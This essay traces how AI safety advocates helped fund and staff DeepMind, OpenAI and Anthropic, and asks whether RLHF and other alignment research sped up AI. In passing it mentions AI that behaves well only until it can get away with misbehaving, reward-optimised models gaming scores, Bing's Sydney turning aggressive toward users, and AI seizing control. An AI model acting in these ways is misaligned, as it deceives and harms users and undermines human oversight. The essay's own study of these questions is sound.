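Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, was worried about AGI before the company existed. Richard Ngo, who later worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, recalls in *What just happened?* that Legg was an early member of LessWrong, the online forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and gave talks warning about the risk. In 2011, a year after the company began, Legg gave LessWrong an interview that NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* calls very candid about the dangers. At the end of that year he repeated his forecast for human-level AI, giving 2025 as the most likely date. So at least one founder believed from the start that he was working towards something very dangerous that would probably arrive in his lifetime.

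DeepMind's first big investor came through the same circles. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, another of the founders, spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute and funded by the billionaire Peter Thiel. The "singularity" is the moment when machines start improving themselves faster than people can follow. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited, and the lecture was a pretext for a minute with Thiel. He spent that minute talking about why the bishop and the knight in chess have different strengths but the same value. Business Insider reports that Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. This matches Hodson's figure of £1.4 million, out of £2 million that DeepMind raised. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits Yudkowsky with a role in introducing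 the founders to their first funder.

Few investors in 2010 would have paid for AGI research, so Thiel's money was probably necessary for DeepMind to start when it did. The safety movement gave Demis Hassabis a speaking slot and an introduction to Thiel. Both were very helpful, but Hassabis had spent a year preparing for one minute with Thiel and might well have reached him some other way. Thiel did not invest out of caution, having said at the previous year's Summit that his biggest fear was the singularity taking too long to arrive.

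Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who became a major funder of work on existential risk, fits the popular story better, but he mattered less to DeepMind. He has said that his fund missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. The money was useful, but DeepMind could probably have raised it elsewhere.

When Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, it promised to set up an ethics board. Hodson reported in 2019 that this promise was part of a contract drafted by senior London barristers, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. All three DeepMind founders reportedly sat on the board. If Hodson's anonymous source was right, Google had given up control of what might become its most valuable asset, and the founders had a serious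 answer to anyone who asked why people afraid of AGI would sell their company to an advertising business.

Outsiders have never been able to check this. The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google several times who sat on the board and whether it had met. The only on-the-record answer came in January 2016, when Hassabis said it was "progressing very well". Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes an early meeting at SpaceX that left Musk convinced that Google would accept no real limit on its power. DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions about the agreement.

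Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third founder, had appointed an independent panel to review the company's health work. In late 2018 Google moved that work into its own health division and the panel closed, which was a bad sign for independent oversight of DeepMind. In 2021 The Verge, following a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that a separate board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" would oversee DeepMind's future work. That meant the parent company's own managers would do the overseeing, whatever the contract said. It remained unclear what had happened to the original board.

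Hodson describes two other sources of independence, the loyalty of DeepMind's researchers to Hassabis and the good publicity their results brought Google. Both depended heavily on Hassabis. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that he began handing over day-to-day control of the lab in August 2026, while saying that humanity stood in "the foothills of the singularity". The founders had expected to need a safeguard at about this point.

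### OpenAI as an answer to DeepMind

Hassabis also helped to frighten Musk about AI, though he presumably didn't mean to start a rival. When the two met at Musk's rocket factory, Musk said people needed a colony on Mars in case AI turned on them. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there. Ben Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), treats this conversation as the moment Musk decided he had to do something about AI himself.

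Sam Altman had reached a similar view by May 2015, when he emailed Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email came out in their later lawsuit. Hagey (2025) reports in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Altman and Thiel had also been discussing DeepMind's progress. According to The Spectator, Altman later called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

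Without fear of AI, therefore, OpenAI's founders would have had no reason to start this particular organisation, whereas DeepMind's founders would still have had reason to start theirs. But OpenAI's founders worried at least as much about who would own AI as about whether anyone could control it. Musk and Altman said at the launch that they wanted there to be many AIs, held by many people, and this alarmed some of the people whose warnings had influenced them.

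One of these was Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog had a large following in the movement. His reply, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), came six days after the announcement. He imagined elites in 1920 who fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a version that anyone can build from car parts but that destroys half the world if built wrong, and they post the plans to every household.

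Alexander described a race between a careful developer, who tests a system for as long as it takes, and a careless one, who doesn't. Because testing takes time, the careful developer can win only with a head start, which he might get if the best researchers understood the danger and joined him. If he publishes his work, he gives up that head start, and the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone. Alexander accepted that openness would be sensible if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. But he thought it could improve very suddenly, and then people would not have time to balance one another's power, even if AI were widely shared.

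Alexander's critique is mostly internal. He quoted Musk's own remark that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and asked why anyone who believed it would publish the designs. He also tried to explain the inconsistency. People in the field had told him that competition was increasing, and he suspected that OpenAI was an act of desperation by people who saw no way to be both careful and fast enough.

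His objection to openness became much less relevant as OpenAI published less, and so far AI has improved more gradually than he feared. His guess about competition has proved much more accurate. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 described the same competitive pressure from inside the companies.

### The $30 million grant

Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, was more hopeful. In March 2017 it announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy 2017). Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing this larger grant, which OpenAI could spend on anything.

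Open Philanthropy openly said it was mainly buying influence. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI and already worked at the cutting edge, and it thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and more analysis of policy problems. Open Philanthropy said it was giving OpenAI much more than it gave groups working only on risk because, if transformative AI came within twenty years, it expected OpenAI to have far more influence over the result than any of them. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

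Open Philanthropy knew about the objections and listed Alexander's essay among its sources. It said it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but saw no clear disagreement with OpenAI's more recent statements. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy was therefore getting technical advice from two OpenAI employees while judging whether OpenAI was good for the world, though none of this shows that the grant was a mistake.

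Hoffman thought the arrangement perverse. He argued that OpenAI, by competing with DeepMind, had destroyed the comfortable lead that might have let DeepMind slow down and check its work. He thought it more likely that the two labs' research would have little to do with superintelligence, but in that case OpenAI would still be drawing money and talented people away from groups that worked on the real problem. He accused no one of bad faith. He thought good people had given money to reduce a danger and that it had gone to the thing most likely to increase it, and he wanted to know how this happened. His question comes close to immanent critique, though he never answered it.

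His second essay, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), noted that OpenAI's backers had pledged a billion dollars, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million was only 3 per cent of its expected funds. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have wanted something else, most likely the approval of the best-known funder in AI safety. Commenters replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and that they had never met anyone who trusted it because of Open Philanthropy. One pointed out that pledged money is not the same as money received. Hoffman answered that it would be worse if the grant did make OpenAI bigger.

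The commenter was right about the pledges. In 2024 OpenAI disclosed that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. By those figures, Open Philanthropy supplied roughly a fifth of the donations, far more than 3 per cent.

Still, the grant came fifteen months after OpenAI was founded, so it cannot have been necessary for that. Defenders say that without it OpenAI would have raised other money sooner, and perhaps set up its for-profit company before 2019. Critics answer that very few attempts at this kind of research succeed, so each extra million paid for another chance at the impressive result OpenAI needed before a company like Microsoft would invest a billion dollars. The grant helped OpenAI on both accounts, but we can't tell from either how much.

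It is harder to see what Open Philanthropy got in return. It had planned to judge the grant by whether OpenAI had become "a significant positive force for reducing potential risks" or was moving that way with Open Philanthropy's help. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. According to secondhand reports, his presence led to good changes that confidentiality agreements prevent people from describing. These reports may be true, but a reader can't give them much weight.

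### Anthropic

The movement's part in Anthropic was much larger. Anthropic's founders had been central to AI safety work at OpenAI, and several had also built OpenAI's most powerful models. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) describes Dario Amodei pressing to train GPT-3, the 2020 language model that came before ChatGPT, on ten thousand of the best chips available, when university laboratories considered ten a luxury. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to increase OpenAI's lead but not release the model immediately. Ngo thinks Amodei's early racing for OpenAI did much to create the problem he now says he is solving by racing for Anthropic.

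Anthropic's early money came largely from people who shared its founders' fears about AI. Jaan Tallinn led the first round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also took part. In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a second round of $580 million, about $500 million of it from FTX. Bankman-Fried was the most famous follower of an idea that the philosopher William MacAskill defended in 2013, that a person may do more good by taking a morally ambiguous job, getting rich and giving the money away than by working for a charity. FTX collapsed seven months after the second round, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

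Of the safety advocates who helped the three labs, Anthropic's founders and early investors came closest to being necessary. Without them, Anthropic would probably have started later or smaller, and perhaps not at all. In 2021 and 2022, few people would have staked hundreds of millions of dollars on a company that had no product and talked mainly about safety. Other investors might still have backed founders with such a record, and Google and Amazon put in billions once ChatGPT had shown how much language models could earn.

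They expected a company that would make the whole field more careful. Tallinn has since said he isn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be doing such dangerous work. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, went further in 2023 when explaining why his organisation was closing a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. He thought the community had played a substantial part in founding all three labs and wished that none of them existed, though he was unsure how much difference the community's involvement had made. He also thought Anthropic's plan depended on trusting its leaders, and that he was only slightly better at judging their character than he had been at judging the character of FTX's leaders.

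### Sending people to the labs

The movement gave the labs money and also helped them find staff. According to Transformer, people who wanted to build AI for everyone's benefit in the early 2010s went to places like DeepMind, which offered more resources, research time and prestige than universities. Later, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to effective altruists, advertised jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic on its job board, where it described the roles as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems.

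After ChatGPT came out, a critic wrote to the staff of 80,000 Hours to object to its listings for jobs at AI labs. The critic said that some of the jobs, including IT support and product management, had little to do with safety, and that the listings described Anthropic as a safety company without mentioning the AI race it had joined. The critic also argued that a lab could use idealistic recruits to look responsible and fend off stricter rules, while the best engineers among them improved its products. 80,000 Hours removed one software job, explaining that it now looked more focused on capabilities than when first advertised, and changed little else.

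Other people defended taking such jobs, even ones with no real power. They argued that someone worried about AI could at least find out what the lab was doing, and that colleagues who saw her every day might take the danger more seriously. She could also report anything reckless the lab did. The critic said this last point was the one that could change his mind, and asked when any of these people would actually blow the whistle. In 2024, after a fresh complaint, Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied that a listing was not an endorsement of the employer. He said he had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety and now listed only its jobs in direct safety work and information security.

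That was a real concession, but it came late and left open whether safety staff also help a lab grow. Nobody has published figures on how many people the board sent to the labs. The board was probably helpful to the labs but not necessary, since companies with this much money and prestige don't lack applicants.

A few senior people mattered far more. Sebastian Mallaby argues in *The Infinity Machine* (2026) that the arrival of Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher from OpenAI, tipped DeepMind towards large language models. Hao gives more of the credit to the success of GPT-3, which persuaded DeepMind to commit resources to what Irving was already urging.

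The movement's readiness to staff the labs may also explain why so few of its members criticised them. Ngo can find only a handful of public discussions before ChatGPT of whether OpenAI was making things worse. He downvoted one that appeared in 2020, and now thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI. He joined the company the following year, and admits that being close to money, prestige and power was a large part of the reason.

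### Would the labs have arisen anyway?

Hao argues that the labs, or at least OpenAI, would not have arisen in anything like the same way without safety advocates. She found that nobody but OpenAI, even in Silicon Valley, was willing to put unlimited money into scaling language models until ChatGPT had shown that it paid off. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design these models use, but the company's leaders rejected a plan by Jeff Dean, the head of its research division, to pool its computing power for one giant model. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such a vague goal.

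Her book and Mallaby's are best read with each author's access in mind. Altman said in 2025 that he had cooperated with only two books about himself and OpenAI, and hers was not one of them. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. This makes him a good source on what Hassabis thought, but perhaps a weaker one on whether Hassabis was right.

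There is also evidence against Hao's conclusion. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Google announced a language model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3. Its leaders were slow to turn such models into products, but they were willing to pay for big ones. DeepMind had started work on its first large language model in 2020. But both projects came after OpenAI had shown with GPT-2 and GPT-3 that scaling worked, and several of Anthropic's future founders had led that work. The projects therefore show that Google would follow, but not how long it would have waited if nobody from the safety movement had gone first.

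## Did alignment research speed up AI?

GPT-3 could continue almost any text, but it was poor at doing what people asked. If someone typed a question, it might reply with more questions, because questions on web pages are often followed by other questions. The labs turned models like this into assistants with a technique that came largely from alignment researchers. The researchers had developed it to make AI follow human wishes, and it also made AI much easier to sell.

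Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the form OpenAI used for language models, has three steps. First, people write good answers to sample requests, and developers train the model to imitate them. Next, the model produces several answers to each request, people rank them, and developers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. If answer A scores *d* points more than answer B, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when A leads by one point. Finally, the model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring answers. Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting too far from where it started, because a model optimised too hard for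 the score will produce answers that score well but that people don't like.

Having people grade answers is expensive. Once the reward model has learned from enough human judgements, it can grade far more answers than people could, which saves most of their time.

### From human feedback to ChatGPT

*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) explains why Christiano wanted to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they judged good. He expected this simple version to fail eventually, because people can't always foresee an action's consequences and an AI might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly. RLHF was a first step towards scalable oversight, which means supervising AI whose work people can't check unaided. One proposal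 for doing this is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges.

Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered starting with artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. The first project taught AI systems simple behaviours in toy environments and went surprisingly well. Geoffrey Irving led most of the work of applying the method to language, which took until 2019, about two and a half times as long as Christiano had planned. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano's team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe then led the group that used it to build InstructGPT.

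Much of the later history comes from *What just happened?*, a participant's memoir that Richard Ngo published in August 2026. Ngo often marks a claim as his own recollection or understanding. He quotes OpenAI's report that its raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. A small model is far cheaper to run, so this result was commercially important.

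The result shows that tuning a model on human judgements can matter more to the people reading its answers than making it a hundred times larger. It does not show that the small model knew more or reasoned better. A comparison with plain GPT-3 also does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the earlier training to imitate written examples. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, told Ngo that the model had probably learned the particular tastes of the people who rated it. Ngo first thought this changed little, but later accepted that it could greatly reduce the hundredfold figure.

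In 2021 John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him calling it alignment work because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. A colleague from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, commenting on Ngo's memoir, recalls arguing at the time that this was obviously a poor reason. Someone who was on the WebGPT team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and RLHF training that ChatGPT used.

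In 2020, Irving and Jack Rae began work at DeepMind on Gopher, the company's first large language model. Irving then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, and the title of the Sparrow paper presented it as an improvement in alignment. Demis Hassabis had expected it to fail because reinforcement learning seemed too easy an answer. He later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Ngo thinks Sparrow was important for Gemini, Google's later family of models.

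Anthropic's first paper described a general assistant that would be "helpful, honest, and harmless". The researchers argued that people working on alignment once had a good excuse for not tackling the problem directly, because they had no capable general AI to study, but no longer did. Ngo finds it absurd that they called this work alignment. He says they were inventing an assistant so that they would have something to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer. In a second paper, Anthropic trained the assistant with RLHF, as OpenAI and DeepMind had done with theirs.

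By the end of 2022, people who thought of themselves as working on alignment had helped build a chatbot at each of the three labs. Ngo thinks OpenAI's papers on RLHF would have differed very little if the researchers had only wanted more capable AI and had enough foresight.

### How much did RLHF matter?

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano still thought his work on RLHF had been worth doing. He argued that researchers need to build a basic method before they can study how it breaks, and that few people will listen to someone who rejects the method because of a problem nobody has seen yet. Debate and similar proposals also use many of the same techniques. He said improvements to RLHF count as alignment research only if they address an important failure.

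As for the harm, he thought RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' income, because imitation worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it by the time it did. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models made him one of the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, though not one of the top ten, and that it had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

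Oliver Habryka was baffled by this. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He quoted an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any earlier consumer application. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he attributed most of that effect to RLHF. He also doubted that others would have done the same work soon, since the only capabilities-focused lab to have set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He left out DeepMind's Sparrow, but Irving had also come to DeepMind from OpenAI, so the omission hardly weakens his argument.

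Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. Two earlier OpenAI models allowed a rough comparison. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and PPO. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. Then Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine, known as Sydney, which soon became aggressive towards users. Habryka took this as evidence of what happens when a company relies on imitation alone, and called Sydney "economically unviable". But he relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and another commenter thought Microsoft had done the training badly.

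Neither Habryka nor Christiano denied that alignment researchers had sped up AI, and their views came closer once they had agreed on what to count. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was only 2 to 5 per cent, and Christiano accepted that. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought it was more like eight to sixteen. These were guesses in a comment thread, made before most of the investment that followed ChatGPT, and they cover the whole product, of which RLHF was one part.

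Christiano also conceded that RLHF had not led to debate and other ways of supervising very capable AI as soon as he had hoped. Most of these methods did not work well even on GPT-3, and he had expected them to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. This damages his case more than a few weeks of acceleration would, because alignment researchers could have let other people develop RLHF and spent those years on something else. Ngo goes further, saying that, to a first approximation, the promised next step never came. He also complains that the original version of Christiano's defence did not mention ChatGPT, which he takes as a sign that Christiano was defending his past self rather than looking for mistakes.

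Irving later left DeepMind for the British government's AI Security Institute. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he wrote that technical safety work inside the labs makes AI safer but also speeds up the whole field. He thought the benefits outweighed the risks in many cases, but found the arguments for this uncomfortable to live with day to day.

### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that some acceleration could be good because it reduces overhang, which is unused potential, such as spare computing power, that could later allow a sudden jump in capability. Suppose the supply of chips doubles every year whatever AI researchers do. If the researchers pause for four years, they will have sixteen times as many chips when they resume, and AI might go from harmless to dangerous in months. If they carry on, they use the chips as they arrive, and AI reaches the dangerous levels sooner but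 passes through them more slowly.

Christiano expected most useful safety work to happen when people had nearly dangerous systems to study, so he valued a month at that stage more than an earlier month. By the same reasoning, he would rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because at $1 billion companies could still increase their spending very quickly. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then react more abruptly.

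All this depends on something else, such as the supply of chips, growing at its own pace. Ngo objects that people in the field never agreed on what that was. Those who wanted better algorithms assumed that hardware would hold AI back later, and those who wanted more investment assumed that something else would. Together they found reasons to speed up nearly everything. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the assumed limit is always whatever nobody in AI safety has yet decided to work on. He remembers Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would increase the overhang.

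Hardware has not grown independently of AI progress either. Ngo cites an estimate that investment in AI accounted for 39 per cent of real American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. If the success of chatbots encouraged people to build more chips and data centres, early progress increased the stock of hardware that it was supposed to use up.

One commenter replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. Its defenders accept that dangerous AI will come sooner, and claim only that progress will be slower once AI is nearly dangerous. Even AI systems that rewrite their own software very fast will do so more slowly on fewer chips. This is a good answer to the objection that rapid self-improvement makes the argument incoherent. But another commenter pointed out that self-improvement now seems likely to begin just when spending on chips is rising fastest, so the attempt to use up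 the overhang may have been timed about as badly as possible. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight and finds most of Christiano's reasoning solid, thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. The case for RLHF doesn't need these arguments, which are its weakest part.

### Pessimization

Ngo cares more about how so many careful people found reasons to do what suited their employers than about how many weeks RLHF sped up AI by. He uses "pessimization" to mean the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. He says that people with this tendency can't be trusted with great power, and neither can communities that fail to hold them accountable.

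Ngo thinks this happened to alignment research in two ways. Individual researchers justified projects by asking what would happen without them. That question has so many possible answers that an ambitious person can nearly always find one that favours the project he already wants to do. The community then failed to correct them, because its members feared criticising powerful people and were used to assuming good faith. Ngo includes himself, and says he flinched from the idea that Altman might not mean what he said.

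Ngo's critique is immanent because he starts from the field's own aim of advancing alignment faster than capabilities. He explains why sincere people kept defeating that aim. He also wants them to see themselves differently and to give up the idea that work called "alignment research" is reliably good for the world.

But Ngo does not claim to know that speeding AI up was bad overall, since he distrusts calculations on that scale, including his own. One commenter objected to his word "pessimization", arguing that people pessimize a goal only if they leave it worse off than if they had done nothing, and that Ngo can't show this without weighing the harm they did against the good. Another suggested that he had a better case on the narrower aim of differential progress, where it is enough to show that people who promised to favour alignment mostly advanced capabilities. Ngo agreed with the second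 commenter, though this is a more modest charge than "pessimization" suggests.

Some of Ngo's evidence has weakened too. He had written that Dario Amodei was unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with more data and computing power. He withdrew this claim after one reader showed him evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper by about six months and another reported hearing that Amodei had opposed publishing it. He also learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky had praised an early RLHF paper at the time, which made him slightly more inclined to think RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight. But Yudkowsky mainly liked how the researchers had measured the method's breakdown under pressure.

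Marks recognised himself in the story, and said he would have made the same choices as Christiano. If those choices had made things worse, he would have to rethink his career, but he was not convinced that they had. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are failures of alignment, so he thinks almost any real progress on alignment will make the products more valuable and speed up investment. If he is right, critics need to show more than that alignment researchers helped to sell AI. Marks also listed ways today's AI could have been worse, such as having no stream of readable text that roughly shows its reasoning. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of them to luck.

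Jan Kulveit says that in early 2023 his research group in Prague, Alignment of Complex Systems, discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem, as people do with pen and paper. These seemed like easy gains, so the group wrote nothing about them and continued its theoretical work. It got roughly no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has since improved. Kulveit thinks that if the group had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known.

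He made the same point about Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo admires for the way he left OpenAI. Someone with even better judgement might never have joined, and then hardly anyone would have heard of him. Outsiders can't easily check what a group chose not to publish, and having an idea doesn't mean the group could have made it work. But Kulveit's account helps explain the pattern Ngo describes, because a field that rewards only visible results will end up with leaders who produced some. Ngo replied that communities that credit restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small. A group could still run out of money before then.

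### Measuring safety apart from capability

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that safety researchers measure how their methods affect capabilities. They criticised the use of human preferences in particular, because people prefer cleverer assistants. Researchers who train a model on preferences about summaries or computer code may therefore be making it more intelligent in general, even if they call those preferences "human values". Their examples included Anthropic's paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant.

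Two years later, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks, applied the idea to the field's own tests in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models on a dozen tests of capability, such as mathematics and general knowledge. They then gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of scores varies most. For the chat models, this score captured about 71 per cent of the variation across the tests. They compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety test. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

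| Safety test for chat models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY, used in research on scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treating social groups alike in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
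| Not simply repeating the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. By that standard, several of the safety tests were in effect capability tests, and Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of those they examined were closely tied to capability. A lab can raise its score on such a test by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They also found that people often count research as safety work only because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it.

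The answer could depend on the choice of measure. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. In chat models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while another measure, which leaves accuracy out, had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent.

The study supports part of Ngo's complaint, that "alignment" had become an unreliable label. It does not show that alignment research sped up AI, since scores can correlate across models just because bigger models do better on both kinds of test. A property with a high correlation can still be important. It is good news if truthfulness improves as models grow, though that may be a reason for safety researchers to work on something else.

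Later research complicates the picture by showing that a safety benchmark's correlation with general knowledge can depend on how the benchmark is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five real models. The correlation between R-Judge scores and general knowledge was 0.71 when Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only how often a model correctly labelled safe records as safe.

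Small samples also misled them. With seven models, they seemed to find a trade-off between passing safe records on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark. The correlation was −0.64, but it shrank to 0.02 with 18 models. The 2024 study had more models than this, but its exact percentages still deserve some caution.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that capability and safety gains are only partly correlated, and that training aimed specifically at safety has reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than greater capability alone would predict. Differential progress is therefore possible, at least on some problems. But a system with a better safety score may still be more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-2 could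 not have helped anyone design a weapon. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who develop safety benchmarks. Some doubted that such benchmarks mean much, and participants were often unsure whether anyone used the ones they had built.

### Automating alignment research

The same dispute has now moved to AI systems that do alignment research. Ngo says Anthropic has pushed hard towards this over the past year. He thinks a model that gets better at alignment research will also get better at capabilities research, since both involve much the same skills. He suggests that if labs had tried this a few years ago, their systems might well have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

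Marks defends a version of the plan in which each generation of AI must not seize control and must be able and willing to help people make the next one safe. He argues that if this has any chance of working, even small improvements in today's models are valuable, because those models will help with the next step. He especially wants AI that is good at work nobody can score automatically, such as investigating an incident and writing an accurate report. He concedes that AI speeds up such work much less than it does tasks with checkable answers, but thinks the situation could be a lot worse. The OpenAI researcher who had argued against WebGPT thinks the case for training models to do conceptual research is very tenuous, and wishes people would stop doing it.

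Marks also said that he publishes less of his own work than he used to. Some of it is too dull to write up or reveals too much about how Anthropic trains its models. Some also makes models more commercially valuable, and to publish that he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win the commercial race or worry about accelerating competitors.

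## When is "it backfired" a good argument?

Ngo's complaint about alignment research is a kind of argument much older than AI. For more than two hundred years, people have told reformers that their efforts would produce the opposite of what they wanted. The economist Albert Hirschman concluded in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) that people make this argument far more often than it is true. Anyone who says that AI safety has made AI more dangerous is making the same argument and has to answer his doubts.

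Hirschman wrote against the American conservatives of the 1980s who wanted to cut back the welfare state. As Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, had already observed, opponents of a popular reform seldom attack its aim. They say they share the aim, sincerely or not, and find something wrong with the way of pursuing it. He named the three arguments he kept finding:

- Perversity thesis: the reform will produce the opposite of its aim.
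- Futility thesis: the reform will leave everything important as it was.
- Jeopardy thesis: the reform will endanger some earlier achievement that people value.

The perversity thesis is a strong claim. A policy is perverse in Hirschman's sense only if it makes things worse in the very respect it was supposed to improve. Falling short of its goal or having bad side effects isn't enough.

Hirschman's earliest case is Edmund Burke, who predicted in 1790 that the French revolutionaries' dream of equality would end in an "ignoble oligarchy". After the Terror and Napoleon, the German economist Adam Müller turned this prediction into a law of history by claiming that people who break their chains without religion always sink into deeper slavery. A century after Burke, the French writer Gustave Le Bon thought parliaments would pass so many laws to protect liberty and equality that bureaucrats would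 end up in charge.

Critics of England's Poor Laws said that public relief encouraged idleness and so created the poverty it was meant to cure. In 1834 Parliament acted on this theory by making the workhouse the only form of help, and the authorities made workhouses humiliating enough to keep people away. The outcry was so great that, in Hirschman's view, the argument stayed discredited for generations, until American writers such as Charles Murray revived it. People who act on a false claim that a policy backfired can evidently do a lot of harm themselves.

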